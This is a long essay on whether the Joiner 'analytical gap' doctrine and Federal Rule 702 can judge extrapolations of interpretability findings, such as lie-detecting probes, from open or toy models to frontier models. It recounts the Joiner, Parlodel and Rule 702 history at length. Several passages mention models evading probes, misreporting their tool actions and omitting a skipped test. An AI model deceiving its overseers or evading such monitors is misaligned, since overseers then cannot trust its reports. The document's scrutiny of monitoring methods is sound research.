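# The analytical-gap doctrine and the extrapolation of interpretability results from one AI model to another

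## Expert evidence, model internals and the inference between them

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces its outputs. A common inference in the field is that a probe that detects lying in an open-weight model will also detect lying in a frontier model. A probe is a simple classifier that reads some property, here lying, from a model's internal activity. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, so outsiders can examine its internals. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, and its developer usually keeps the parameters private. The inference needs justification because the experiment was on one model (the studied model) and the conclusion is about another (the target model).

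In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. The Court upheld the exclusion of experts who had reasoned from tumours in infant mice to an electrician's lung cancer. It did not object to extrapolation itself, which it said trained experts commonly do, but it allowed judges to refuse an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's word, an *ipse dixit* ("he himself said it").

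### The judge, the jury and the expert

In an American jury trial, the judge decides which evidence the jury may hear, and the jury decides what happened. An ordinary witness testifies to what she saw or heard. An expert witness may also give an opinion based on knowledge the jurors lack, for instance that a chemical caused a disease. In federal courts, Rule 702 requires the party offering the expert, called the proponent, to show that the opinion is more likely than not reliable enough to be heard. GovInfo's *Rules of Evidence*, the government's printing, gives the rule with the drafting committee's notes.

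The judge's role as gatekeeper comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Until then, many courts had followed the *Frye* test, which required a scientific technique to be generally accepted in its field. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court dropped that requirement for federal courts and told trial judges to ensure that scientific testimony is relevant and reliable. It suggested that they consider whether the technique can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it errs, what standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. None of these factors is decisive alone. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the judge's duty to all expert testimony.

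The drafters' note to the 2000 revision of Rule 702 adds considerations from the case law. One, for which it cites *Joiner*, is whether the expert has moved without justification from an accepted premise to an unfounded conclusion. This consideration closely fits the probe inference, because the premise that the probe works on the open model may be sound even if the conclusion has no support.

Lawyers distinguish admissibility (whether the jury may hear the evidence) from weight (how much the evidence counts once heard). The 2000 note gives a case for each. In *Claar v. Burlington Northern* the court excluded experts who had failed to consider other obvious causes of the plaintiff's condition. In *Ambrosini v. Labarraque* the court treated some remaining possible causes as a matter of weight, provided the expert had considered and reasonably ruled out the most obvious causes. An expert who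 relies on a probe but never asked whether the target model differs from the studied one resembles the *Claar* experts. An expert who checked the main differences and left a few minor ones open would probably be allowed to testify, but would face cross-examination about them.

The proponent of an expert opinion has to show that it is reliable, not that it is correct, so two experts who contradict each other may both meet the standard for admission. The drafters described exclusion as the exception, and cross-examination and contrary evidence as the usual remedies for a shaky opinion. They also left room for experts who only teach the jury general principles, such as how blood clots, without applying them to the case. A researcher could testify this way about how probes work. But testifying that a probe would catch a particular company's model lying applies the science to the facts, and that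 step needs its own support.

### Parameters, activations and what researchers do with them

A language model is a long calculation that turns a text into a prediction of the next token, which is a word or part of one. Its *parameters* are the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model runs. In the formula y = 2x + 1, the parameters are 2 and 1. Large language models typically have billions of parameters (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025, *Explainability of Large Language Models*). *Activations* are the numbers that the calculation produces along the way for a particular input. When x = 3 in the formula, the activation is 7. Changing x changes the activation but not the parameters.

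Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a sequence of *layers*. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and each layer adds to those numbers. For the word "bank" in "river bank", the list might at first represent little beyond the word itself, but several layers later it might also represent the meaning "riverside".

*Attention heads* inside the layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. The queries Q and keys K are numbers derived from the tokens, and their product scores how well each earlier token matches the current one. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores moderate. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head uses them to take a weighted average of the values V, the content it passes on. If two earlier tokens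 have scaled scores of 2 and 0, their weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, so the head passes on mostly the first token's content. Some heads do one simple thing. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026), a survey of the field, mentions heads that attend mainly to the token immediately before the current one.

A *circuit* is a set of connected components that carries out a particular computation. *ADAG* (2026), a paper on tracing circuits automatically, defines it as the part of the model's calculation that remains after discarding everything irrelevant to the output being studied. The standard example is the indirect-object circuit, which completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers find such components through activation patching. They run the model on a corrupted sentence, such as one with different names,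 restore one component's activations from the original sentence, and check whether the model gives the right answer again.

A linear *probe* multiplies each activation in a layer by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples, such as a thousand true statements and a thousand false ones. According to Naseem, linear probes detect false statements with reasonable accuracy but are less reliable when the deception is sophisticated or when training has taught the model to evade them. Naseem also cautions that a probe can detect information that the model does not use.

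*Steering* is one way to test whether a model uses the information a probe detects. Researchers add a chosen list of numbers to the activations while the model runs and observe its behaviour. If adding a "truthfulness" direction makes the answers more truthful, changing those activations affects what the model does, which a probe's accuracy alone cannot establish.

A probe has one weight for each activation it reads, so researchers cannot use it unchanged on a model whose layers have a different width. Even when the widths match, separate training runs generally arrange the activations differently. The opening inference therefore has to be that if researchers collect the same kind of examples from the frontier model and fit a new probe to them, the new probe will work about as well as the old one did.

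### Why the studied model is seldom the target

Outsiders cannot patch or probe a model whose parameters they do not have. Even with the parameters, patching is difficult because it takes a great many runs. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, carried out 44,596 interventions to check their labels for groups of components. This was feasible because they used publicly available tools on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They note that even in models of this kind, circuits contain thousands of nodes for a short prompt. Understanding a network completely requires going smaller still, to a toy model, which is a very small network trained on an artificial task.

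The frontier model is larger than the small model whose results are being extrapolated. Atakishiyev and colleagues point to numerous studies in which larger models far outperform smaller ones at reasoning and following instructions, and skill at deceiving could well grow with these abilities. The frontier model has also learned from different and usually more data, so a concept that occupies one direction in the small model's activations may occupy several in the frontier model's.

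In later training, developers adjust the model with human ratings and other signals. Naseem cites circuit analysis in which this training mainly changed components involved in style and in how a response begins, while leaving the circuits for knowledge and reasoning largely unchanged. If that holds generally, a finding about how models recall facts should be more likely to remain true after later training than a finding about how they refuse requests. Honesty is harder to classify because it involves both the model's knowledge and how it responds.

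Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, so a lie may develop over thousands of tokens, whereas the probe's training examples may have been single sentences. These models also use tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. A model with tools can mislead by doing something other than what it reports or by leaving out a step, and a probe fitted to false statements has not been trained on examples of that behavior.

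### Three inferences

The chapters that follow examine three inferences, and the gap lies in a different place in each.

Inferring how a large language model works from a toy model requires the most extrapolation. Researchers may work out how a one-layer network does clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2, and someone may then conclude that large language models add in the same way. The researchers may understand the toy model almost completely, but it has never processed a sentence, and nothing in its training ensured that its method would match any other model's.

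An inference from a small or open model starts from a system that does process language. Examples include the inference from the probe for lying and the inference from a circuit in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, to today's models. The studied model and the target often share an architecture and have learned from broadly similar text, which gives the inference some support. Anyone drawing it still has to account for differences in size, later training, long reasoning and tools.

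Generalizing from a single circuit or a few prompts can fail even within one model. Researchers trace how a model answers a handful of questions and conclude that it answers all questions of that kind in the same way. Full access to a frontier model does not remove this gap, because the conclusion still covers prompts they did not study.

One argument may contain several of these steps, as when an expert cites a circuit found on a few prompts in a small model to support a general claim about a large one. Each step needs its own evidence that what holds for the case studied also holds for the case the conclusion is about.

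### The state of the legal authority

Applying *Joiner* to these inferences is an analogy, since no judge screens research papers. A court must rule yes or no on the evidence the parties have brought, while a researcher who finds a gap can run another experiment, or keep the conclusion with less confidence. Under the analogy, whoever draws the conclusion still bears the burden of proof, and the question is still whether these particular data support this particular opinion.

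As of December 2026, no published court ruling or paper appears to apply *Joiner* or Rule 702 to evidence about a model's internals. *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025), written for American judges, notes that case law on AI of any kind is limited. Baker and Hobart expect that even when precedents accumulate, courts will still have to examine each system and its use on the specific facts.

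However, nothing suggests that interpretability evidence would be exempt from Rule 702. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), writing as chair of the federal committee that drafts these rules, took it as settled that Rule 702 applies when a testifying expert uses AI to reach a conclusion. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin reads the rules the same way in an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). The gap he sees in them concerns non-expert witnesses, such as a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT named the culprit. An interpretability researcher would testify as an expert and so fall outside that gap.

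Furman's committee tried to fill that hole with a new Rule 707, which would hold AI output offered without an expert to the standards of Rule 702. In May 2026 it decided not to advance the draft for the time being. The rule is now more than three years from taking effect at the earliest, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the project. The note attached to the draft is still relevant because it addresses extrapolation. A judge applying it would consider whether anyone had validated the AI process in circumstances "sufficiently similar to the case at hand", and whether the training data represented the population in the case. By that measure, the value of a test on an open model depends on how closely that model resembles the target.

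Other writing on AI and evidence mostly concerns a system's output, such as an alert about a break-in to a computer network. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats explainability as a necessary condition for admitting such output, because a court has to know how the system reached its conclusion and with what certainty. The draft note is less strict. An unexplainable process would usually fail under it, but Furman and his colleagues would let the proponent overcome this with validation studies that establish a low error rate. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2026) adds that states that still use *Frye* face a difficulty because forensic AI has no single professional consensus for a court to consult. Faegre Drinker's *Treat Your AI Like an Opposing Expert* (2026), a law firm's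 advice to attorneys on judging what a chatbot tells them, refers to *Joiner*. This literature treats an explanation as a means of checking an output, but when a researcher testifies about a circuit or a probe, the explanation is itself the opinion that needs checking.

Two works from 2026 do treat interpretability results as evidence, though under other standards. *Who Put the I in AI?* is a philosophical paper on whether a machine's statements about itself can ever count as evidence. Under its standard, researchers would first need to identify the internal state independently of the statements it is meant to explain, and then intervene on that state while keeping the prompt the same. A probe reading alone would not meet this standard.

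The other work, *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), is an experiment on whether circuits could document how an AI system reaches its decisions, as the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to do. Mahale searched for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings, all registered in advance and taken from published implementations. Of these, 7,561 produced a claim about how the model does the task. When the claims were compared in pairs, 73.2% of the pairs disagreed. Standardising the metric for evaluating a circuit, which was the most influential choice, reduced this to 59.4%, and removing circuit size from the claim and holding it fixed left 27.1%.

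This result comes from one small model and one task, so anyone who applies it to circuit research generally also needs bridging evidence. But the claims conflicted before anyone had extrapolated to another model. Under Rule 702, that is a flaw in the method, and a judge might exclude an expert for it before considering the analytical gap.

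## General Electric v. Joiner: from infant mice to an electrician

Robert Joiner became an electrician for the city of Thomasville, Georgia, in 1973, and spent 40 to 50% of his time working on the city's transformers. A transformer holds a dielectric fluid, usually a mineral oil, that cools and insulates its parts. To repair one, Joiner drained the oil and dried the core for days under football-field lights until it smoked. He also had to put his hands and arms into the fluid to reach the parts. It splashed into his eyes, and he swallowed a little of it. This account comes from the trial judge's opinion in *Joiner v. General Electric Co.* (Evans, 1994).

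The oil should have been free of polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), fire-resistant industrial chemicals that Congress banned in 1978 with a few exceptions. But in 1983 the city found PCBs in some of its transformers. Over the next ten years it tested about 2,668 transformers, and roughly one in five had more than 50 parts per million, the threshold for federal regulation.

In 1991 doctors diagnosed Joiner, then 37, with small-cell lung cancer. He had smoked for about eight years, reaching a pack a day by the end, and had quit a decade earlier. Both his parents smoked, and his mother and a maternal uncle had died of lung cancer. In 1992 he and his wife sued Monsanto, which had made PCBs, and General Electric and Westinghouse, which had made transformers and dielectric fluid.

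His experts did not deny that smoking played a part. They relied on a two-stage account of cancer, in which an initiator alters a cell, which stays harmless until a promoter turns it cancerous. One of them, Arthur Frank, argued that lung cancer is extremely rare at 37 even among smokers, so tobacco had probably been only the initiator. Arnold Schecter and Daniel Teitelbaum argued that the promoter was PCBs, together with furans and dioxins, related toxic compounds that they said form when PCBs burn.

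It was unclear how much of this had entered Joiner's body. A sample of his fat contained 0.3 parts per million of PCBs, below the average of 0.4 or 0.5 for North Americans who never worked with them. Schecter replied that weight loss, cancer treatment and the passage of time made the low reading unreliable. Evans thought a jury could reasonably decide either way on whether Joiner had been exposed to PCBs.

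### Three courts

She nevertheless excluded the experts, for two reasons. They had assumed that Joiner was exposed to furans and dioxins, but no test had found either in the city's transformers. Schecter had testified that furans can form at 200 degrees centigrade, but the plaintiffs had cited no expert evidence that the fires or the drying lights reached that temperature. The experts' opinions about PCBs, furans and dioxins therefore did not fit a case in which the evidence supported exposure only to PCBs.

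Evans's other reason would have applied even if the experts had spoken only of PCBs. She found that the research they cited did not support their opinion, and she did not ask whether it had been done properly. She drew on *Turpin v. Merrell Dow* (1992), a case about whether the pregnancy drug Bendectin caused birth defects. The appeals court in *Turpin* called animal studies the backbone of much evidence about biological hazards. But nobody had explained why the doses given to rats and rabbits would let a jury conclude anything about women who took the drug as prescribed, and the court called this missing explanation an "analytical gap", the phrase *Joiner* later made famous. Without his experts, Joiner had no evidence of causation, and Evans ruled for the companies without a trial.

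A divided appeals court reversed Evans. In *Joiner v. General Electric Company*, Barkett (1996) wrote for the majority that Evans had done the jury's job by disagreeing with the experts' conclusions. Evans had discussed six studies, while the experts had discussed the work of at least thirteen researchers and reports from the World Health Organization. Barkett wrote that pieces of evidence that prove little separately can be the "building blocks of a perfectly reasonable conclusion". She also held that appeals courts should be especially strict when reviewing a decision to exclude an expert.

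The dissenting judge, Edward Smith, thought the majority had answered an objection nobody had made. Evans had asked how these particular animal studies fitted this case, and had not rejected animal studies in general. Smith said the side offering the evidence had to fill the gap. He also wanted each step of an expert's reasoning examined separately, so that an unsound step would not be admitted on the strength of a sound one. In a footnote, he said the fit would have been self-evident if the lawsuit had been about mice given high doses of PCBs.

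In December 1997 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed again. All nine justices agreed that appeals courts should review decisions to admit and to exclude experts by the same standard, abuse of discretion. Under that standard an appeals court overturns the trial judge only for a clear error, even if it would have decided differently. Eight justices also held that Evans had acted within her discretion, a part of the opinion that Justice John Paul Stevens did not join.

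### The mice

Joiner's experts relied on two studies in which infant mice developed lung tumours after researchers gave them PCBs. Those mice differed from Joiner in the following ways.

| | The mice | Joiner |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Mouse | Human |
| Age | Infant, still suckling | Adult |
| Dose | Up to 500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight | Unmeasured, but far smaller |
| Route | Directly into the stomach or the lining of the abdomen | Fluid on the skin, with splashes in the eyes and mouth |
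| Concentration | Undiluted PCBs | Generally 0 to 500 parts per million in oil |
| Tumour | Alveologenic adenoma | Small-cell carcinoma |

Scaled by body weight alone, the mice's dose of 500 milligrams per kilogram comes to 40 grams for a man of 80 kilograms. Oil with 500 parts per million of PCBs contains half a gram per kilogram, so Joiner would have had to absorb all the PCBs in 80 kilograms of it. High doses are useful in the laboratory because they make a rare effect visible in a small number of animals. But applying the result to low doses requires a reason to think the effect persists there, and another of Joiner's experts, Larry Robertson, had conceded that the tumours in these mice depended on the dose.

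The type of tumour in the mice caused confusion. Evans learned from a dictionary that an adenoma is normally benign, but Robertson had testified that the mice developed cancer. Evans could not check because neither side had given her the mouse studies. The companies conceded that the mice had some form of lung cancer, so she assumed that they had a different kind from Joiner's.

The experiments did resemble Joiner's history in one respect, the order of exposure, although none of the three courts discussed it. The researchers had given the mice a known initiating carcinogen before the PCBs, and Joiner's theory had the same order, with tobacco as the initiator. A careful expert could have started with this similarity and then addressed the differences in dose, age and tumour type one at a time.

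The Supreme Court also counted it against Joiner that no study had found the effect in adult mice, and that one of his experts, Teitelbaum, had admitted that none had found it in any other species. Teitelbaum had actually said in his deposition that he did not think anybody had looked. Not having tested a species is different from testing it and finding no effect, but neither helps the side with the burden of proof, so the distinction made little difference to admissibility.

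Joiner's lawyers answered these objections by defending the use of animal studies in general, which the companies had never wholly disputed. Schecter came closest to explaining why the mouse results might apply to Joiner. He testified that government health agencies regard animal results as relevant to people, and that human cells have the same parts as animal cells and respond in a similar way. This is a fair reason for doing experiments on mice, but it applies to any chemical at any dose, so it could not answer objections about the particular chemical and dose in the case. Pointing out that the studied model and the target model are both transformers is a similarly general defense of a probe result.

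### Four studies of people

The experts also relied on four epidemiological studies, which examine patterns of disease in human populations. Two of them involved the right chemical but very few deaths. Bertazzi and colleagues had followed workers exposed to PCBs at an Italian capacitor factory. Lung cancer deaths were higher than expected, but the researchers wrote that they apparently had no grounds for linking the deaths to the plant, because the numbers were small, the increase was not statistically significant, and nobody had suggested such a risk before.

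Zack and Musch had studied workers at Monsanto's PCB plant in Sauget, Illinois. Three of the white men there had died of lung cancer, when 0.94 deaths would be expected. That is more than three times the normal rate, but with so few deaths it could easily be luck. If deaths occur independently and 0.94 is the true average, three or more will occur about 7% of the time, which is above the conventional 5% cutoff for statistical significance.

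The other two studies had significant results but involved the wrong exposure. Ronneberg and colleagues counted ten lung cancer deaths among Norwegian cable workers, against 3.9 expected. The workers had handled mineral oil, and the report never mentioned PCBs. Ronneberg and colleagues warned that the finding did not necessarily extend to other mineral oils, and some of the workers had also been exposed to asbestos and tobacco smoke. Joiner had worked with mineral oil too, so the study might have had some value in a claim about the oil itself, but his claim was about the oil's contaminants, including PCBs.

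The last study, by Kuratsune and colleagues, concerned Japanese people who had eaten contaminated rice oil in the Yusho incident. Lung cancer deaths among the men were significantly high. But the oil contained furans and dioxins as well as PCBs, and the study did not adjust for smoking. Teitelbaum himself called this evidence "suggestive but not convincing".

### What the Court held and what it left open

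Joiner still had a serious legal argument, because *Daubert* had told judges to look only at an expert's principles and methods, not at the conclusions they generate, and Evans had plainly looked at conclusions. The Supreme Court replied that "conclusions and methodology are not entirely distinct from one another". It said that a court "may conclude" that the analytical gap is too great, which allows judges to exclude *ipse dixit* opinions but does not require them to exclude every one.

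The reply can be read to mean that an expert's method includes every step from the data to the opinion. If an expert describes two mouse experiments accurately and then announces what caused a man's cancer, he has given no method for the final step that anyone can inspect. A judge can notice that without having a view on whether PCBs cause cancer. But if the expert does give reasons for the final step, it is harder to call them inadequate without judging the conclusion, and the Court's opinion offers little guidance on how far a judge may go.

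The holding is narrower than its reputation. The Court left open whether animal studies can ever support an expert's opinion, saying that this "was not the issue", and faulted Joiner for failing to explain how and why his experts could extrapolate from these particular studies. It did not find that PCBs are harmless, or that Evans would have been wrong to let the jury hear the experts. As Stevens pointed out, a standard that defers to the trial judge would often protect the opposite ruling too. The case also continued, because the appeals court's finding that Joiner might have been exposed to furans and dioxins still stood. In *Joiner v. General Electric Company* (1998), a brief unsigned order, the Eleventh Circuit returned the case to Evans with the question of furans and dioxins still open.

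This limits what anyone can take from *Joiner* outside a courtroom. The case supports asking the person who extrapolates to address the known differences between the studied model and the target, and treating silence as a failure to carry the burden. The 2023 amendment to Rule 702 later made that burden explicit. *Joiner* doesn't support a general rule against evidence from small or old language models.

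### Weak studies taken together

Stevens agreed that each study was unpersuasive by itself, but objected that Joiner's experts had never claimed otherwise. They had used what they called a weight-of-the-evidence method, in which an experienced scientist reaches an overall judgment by considering all the studies and the patient's history together. The Environmental Protection Agency assesses cancer risks in much the same way, and the companies' own experts had done so in this case. Stevens did not consider this junk science. His example of junk science was a phrenologist predicting from the shape of a defendant's skull that he would be dangerous. Stevens thought an expert could reasonably have inferred from the Italian and Monsanto studies, with others, that PCBs promote lung cancer.

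Justice Stevens was also uneasy about the record, which contained only one of the studies. Judge Evans had ruled on the others from excerpts in the parties' briefs. Stevens rejected the majority's remark that methods and conclusions are not entirely distinct. He thought they were as distinct as means and ends, and that the jury should judge the strength of a conclusion.

The statistical part of his objection is sound. Suppose a second PCB plant had reported the same figures as Monsanto's. Either result alone could arise by chance about 7% of the time. Together, the two plants would have six deaths against 1.88 expected, which would happen by chance only about 1.3% of the time. Two results that are not significant separately can be significant together, and a judge who dismisses them one at a time can miss this.

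But pooling studies only reduces the risk that a result is due to chance. Studying ten times as many Norwegian cable workers would have revealed nothing more about PCBs. Pooling also doesn't remove a fault that all the studies share. When a probe detects lying in five small open-weight models, the result is less likely to be a fluke than if it had worked in only one, but we still don't know whether the probe would work in a large model.

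A better argument for combining evidence is that different kinds of study can make up for each other's weaknesses. Results in mice may not hold for people, but the mice had not been exposed to asbestos or smoking. The studies of factory workers avoided the problem of applying animal results to people, though the workers had been exposed to other hazards. If both kinds of study implicate PCBs, an alternative explanation for one result does not explain the other. Barkett's building blocks are best understood this way, and the philosopher Susan Haack's *An Epistemologist in the Bramble-Bush* (2001) makes the idea more precise with its account of evidence.

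Haack compares evidence to a crossword. An entry is more reasonable the better it fits its clue and the entries that cross it, the more secure those entries are independently, and the more of the puzzle is complete. Interlocking evidence can be very strong, but a doubtful entry weakens every entry that crosses it. Her scientific example is a meteorite from Mars, found in Antarctica, with chemical residues that might be traces of bacteria. One scientist argued that no single line of evidence was definitive but that early Martian life was the simplest explanation for all the evidence together. Others replied that volcanic vents could have produced the residues, that the rock could have picked up the bacteria in Antarctica, or that the instruments had created the traces.

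These tests partly support each side in *Joiner*. Barkett and Stevens have the stronger argument on completeness, because Evans considered only part of what the experts had read. The experts' case is weak on independent security. Besides assuming that furans and dioxins were present, Teitelbaum had assumed that virtually all the city's oil contained PCBs at 50 to a few thousand parts per million, but the city's tests put about four in five transformers below that range. It is hard to say how well the studies supported the conclusion when taken together, because nobody had explained how they fitted. Teitelbaum said of his procedure, "I have to put them all together in my mind". That may be an honest account of expert judgment, but it does not let anyone else check the result.

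Haack gives Stevens less support for separating method from conclusion. She denies that science has a special method that guarantees progress, and she argues that judgments about evidence depend on background beliefs. She gives the example of a hiring committee that disagrees about whether the way a candidate writes the letter f is relevant. It is relevant only if handwriting indicates character. Similarly, the mouse studies are relevant to Joiner only if infant mice and adult men respond to PCBs alike in the respects that matter, which is a question of biology. A judge who has to decide whether the evidence fits the case cannot leave all such questions to the jury. This worried Justice Stephen Breyer, who joined the majority but noted that judges are not scientists and encouraged them to appoint independent experts.

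The majority dealt with the dispute briefly, saying that Evans could find the studies insufficient "whether individually or in combination". It had gone through them individually but offered no analysis of the combination. That is a weakness in the opinion, though it does not follow that the experts should have been allowed to testify. Anyone arguing from combined evidence still has to explain which study resolves which doubt, and there is no sign in any of the opinions that Joiner's side did so.

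### From ergot to bromocriptine

A few years later, several courts applied *Joiner* to a different kind of extrapolation. The drug Parlodel stopped milk production in women who had just given birth. About 9 million American women had taken it for that purpose, according to the Tenth Circuit in *Hollander v. Sandoz* (2002). Its active ingredient, bromocriptine, derives from ergot, a substance made from a fungus that attacks cereal grains. Some women had strokes, seizures or heart attacks soon after taking Parlodel and sued the manufacturer, Sandoz, later called Novartis.

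Roney (2002), in *Rider v. Sandoz Pharmaceuticals Corporation*, set out the long chain of reasoning in the stroke cases step by step. Bromocriptine belongs to a class of drugs called ergot alkaloids. Other ergot alkaloids narrow the blood vessels, so bromocriptine probably does too, and animal studies suggest the same. Narrowed vessels can raise blood pressure and cause an ischemic stroke, in which too little blood reaches part of the brain. If they can do that, they can also cause a hemorrhagic stroke, in which a vessel in the brain bursts. The plaintiffs had suffered hemorrhagic strokes.

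The Eighth Circuit had already rejected this reasoning in 2001, in a ruling reproduced in FindLaw's *Glastetter v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corporation*. Tina Glastetter had a stroke at 36, two weeks after giving birth, and her doctors could not identify the cause. Her two expert witnesses used differential diagnosis, which means listing the plausible causes of an illness and ruling them out until the most likely one remains. The court accepted the method but said that Parlodel (bromocriptine) could not be listed until someone showed that it could cause such a stroke at all. One expert had suggested that the drug might behave like its "chemical cousins". The judges gave this suggestion little scientific weight because even a small change in a molecule's structure can radically change what it does.

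The court considered each piece of the other evidence separately. The case reports described women who had strokes after taking the drug, but made little attempt to exclude other causes. No animal study had linked bromocriptine to bleeding in the brain or been designed to test for a link. The court added that it did not discount animal studies in general. It then said, again with little explanation, that the evidence was no stronger taken together than in its parts, so Stevens's complaint about *Joiner* applies here too.

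In *Rider*, Roney and his colleagues found three gaps in the argument. The first was between other ergot drugs and bromocriptine. Ergot drugs are chemically diverse, and the plaintiffs had not offered "even a theory" of why bromocriptine would act by the same mechanism as the others. Two of its widely reported effects, widened blood vessels and low blood pressure, were the opposite of what the plaintiffs alleged. The second gap was between animals and people, since nobody had given a reason to think that their blood vessels were similar enough in the relevant way. The third was between ischemic stroke, which comes from a lack of blood, and hemorrhagic stroke, which comes from bleeding. The argument connected the two mainly through the word "stroke", and the court considered this step the least defensible.

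In *Globetti v. Sandoz Pharmaceuticals, Corp*, a judge in Alabama had reached the opposite conclusion, allowing Melissa Globetti's experts to testify that Parlodel caused her heart attack (Putnam, 2000). Globetti was a healthy 33-year-old nonsmoker with unusually low cholesterol, and she had the heart attack five or six days after her sixth child was born. Imaging showed no blockage in the artery, and her doctors concluded that it had gone into spasm.

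They had evidence about bromocriptine itself. A French researcher named Larrazet had treated a woman who had a heart attack while taking the drug. A month later, with her consent, he gave her another 2.5 milligrams under controlled conditions, and within two hours one of her coronary arteries had narrowed by 70%. They also had experiments on the legs and ears of dogs, the tails of rats and mice, and the tongues of sheep. The experiment on dogs' legs suggested why bromocriptine could have opposite effects. The drug narrowed vessels when resistance to blood flow was low to begin with and widened them when resistance was high, and resistance is low in women who have just given birth.

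Putnam thought it unreasonable to demand a large human study. About 1 to 1.5 women per 100,000 have a heart attack after childbirth, so even a study of a million women would include only 10 to 15 heart attacks. He also said that other judges had set the standard too high in Parlodel cases by asking for something close to scientific certainty.

*Globetti* and *Rider* came out differently partly because different judges decided them. The plaintiffs in *Rider* also argued that the drug could widen or narrow vessels depending on the patient, but Roney's court found their evidence for it unreliable. Putnam and the Eighth Circuit also seem to have used the same textbook differently. Putnam listed Ellenhorn's *Medical Toxicology* among the books that call bromocriptine a risk factor for heart attacks after childbirth, while the Eighth Circuit cited it for the view that bromocriptine does not narrow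 blood vessels at all. Such disagreements can survive because appeals courts defer to trial judges. In *Glastetter*, the appeals judges thought the evidence from patients who had stopped and restarted the drug was stronger than the trial judge had believed, but they still upheld his ruling.

But the injuries also differed, and this explains more of the result. Narrowing a coronary artery can cause a heart attack directly, and Larrazet had watched the narrowing happen. A hemorrhagic stroke requires a dangerous rise in blood pressure and then a burst vessel, and neither followed from his experiment. Roney's court discussed what appears to be the same French case and said it suggested localized arterial spasm at best. The court left *Globetti* undisturbed as a case about a different injury. The same evidence was close to one conclusion and far from another, so it makes little sense to say a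 study has an analytical gap without first stating what it is supposed to prove.

### Chemical relatives and related models

The Parlodel cases are a better guide to inferences between language models than the mouse studies are. An inference from mice to humans changes the body that receives the chemical, while an inference from other ergot drugs to bromocriptine changes the chemical itself, whose properties are in dispute. Similarly, a researcher who reasons from an open-weight model to a frontier one changes the model, whose properties are in dispute in interpretability.

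In both cases, people also expect similarity because the two things belong to the same class. Bromocriptine is an ergot alkaloid with an added bromine atom, and the plaintiffs hoped to infer its effects from its membership of that class. Transformers are also a broad class. They perform the same kinds of operation, but what each one computes depends on its parameters. Extra training may change an open model's parameters only slightly, as adding one atom slightly changes a molecule, but nobody can tell from the size of the change how much of the model's behaviour will differ.

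The court in *Rider* found no reason to believe in a shared mechanism, and philosophers of science also tend to ask for such a reason before they accept an extrapolation. For a probe, that would be a reason to think the target model represents lying in a way the probe can detect. The court's point about the two kinds of stroke also applies to probes. Researchers use the word "deception" both for a false answer to a factual question and for an agent's failure to report that it skipped a test. A probe that detects false answers may be useless for detecting such omissions, even within a single model.

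Bromocriptine itself could also be tested. Once Larrazet had given the drug to a patient and looked at her artery, the behaviour of other ergot drugs mattered much less. The company that built a frontier model can likewise fit a probe to it and measure the error rate. Outsiders without the parameters may have only evidence from related models. Their reliance on it is understandable, but that doesn't make the inference any stronger. Putnam accepted indirect evidence partly because a direct study was impractical, but he also had Larrazet's experiment.

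The mouse comparison is still useful for thinking about scale. Asking whether a mechanism found in a small model persists in a large one is somewhat like asking whether an effect seen at a massive dose persists at a small one, and in both cases measurements at several points in between would help. But toxicologists have long experience of where mice and people agree, while interpretability researchers have had only a few years to compare models. Researchers outside the AI companies often don't even know how many parameters a frontier model has. The structure of bromocriptine was public, so Glastetter's experts could at least have said how it differed from related compounds.

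## The 2023 amendment to Rule 702 and Rutledge v. Walgreen

*Joiner* let judges exclude an opinion that went too far beyond its data, but many judges still left that question to the jury. The committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence responded by changing the text of Rule 702 in two places, effective December 1, 2023.

Before the 2023 amendment, Rule 702 allowed a qualified expert to testify if the expert's knowledge would help the jury, the testimony rested on sufficient facts or data, the principles and methods were reliable, and the expert had "reliably applied" them to the facts of the case. The rule did not specify who had to prove these four conditions or by what standard. The amended rule allows the testimony only if "the proponent demonstrates to the court that it is more likely than not that" all four conditions hold.

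The committee also reworded the last condition, which now requires that the expert's opinion reflect "a reliable application" of those principles and methods to the facts. This shifts the condition from what the expert did to what the expert concludes. Someone who carries out each step of a method correctly and then claims more than the method can support arguably met the old condition but fails the new one, so the text of the rule now in effect includes *Joiner*'s analytical gap.

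### From a phone call to a rule

*The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (Capra, 2024) describes how the changes came about. Capra, a law professor, has been the committee's reporter, in effect its chief drafter, since 1996, and he had wanted a stronger rule than the one that resulted.

The project began with forensic science. In 2016 Eric Lander, who was helping lead a review of forensic evidence for the president's science advisers, called Capra to ask whether the committee could publish standards for such evidence in a note. Capra replied that the committee may write notes only to accompany a rule change. Lander asked whether it could "change a comma" and attach the standards to that. The committee could not do so, but the review convinced Capra that something had to be done. Courts had heard a ballistics expert who was 100% certain of a match and a shoeprint witness whose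 method supposedly had a zero error rate.

Capra first drafted a separate Rule 707 for forensic experts. The committee rejected it, partly because it would have overlapped with Rule 702 and partly because it was unclear which fields counted as forensic. That draft is unrelated to the stalled proposal for a Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence.

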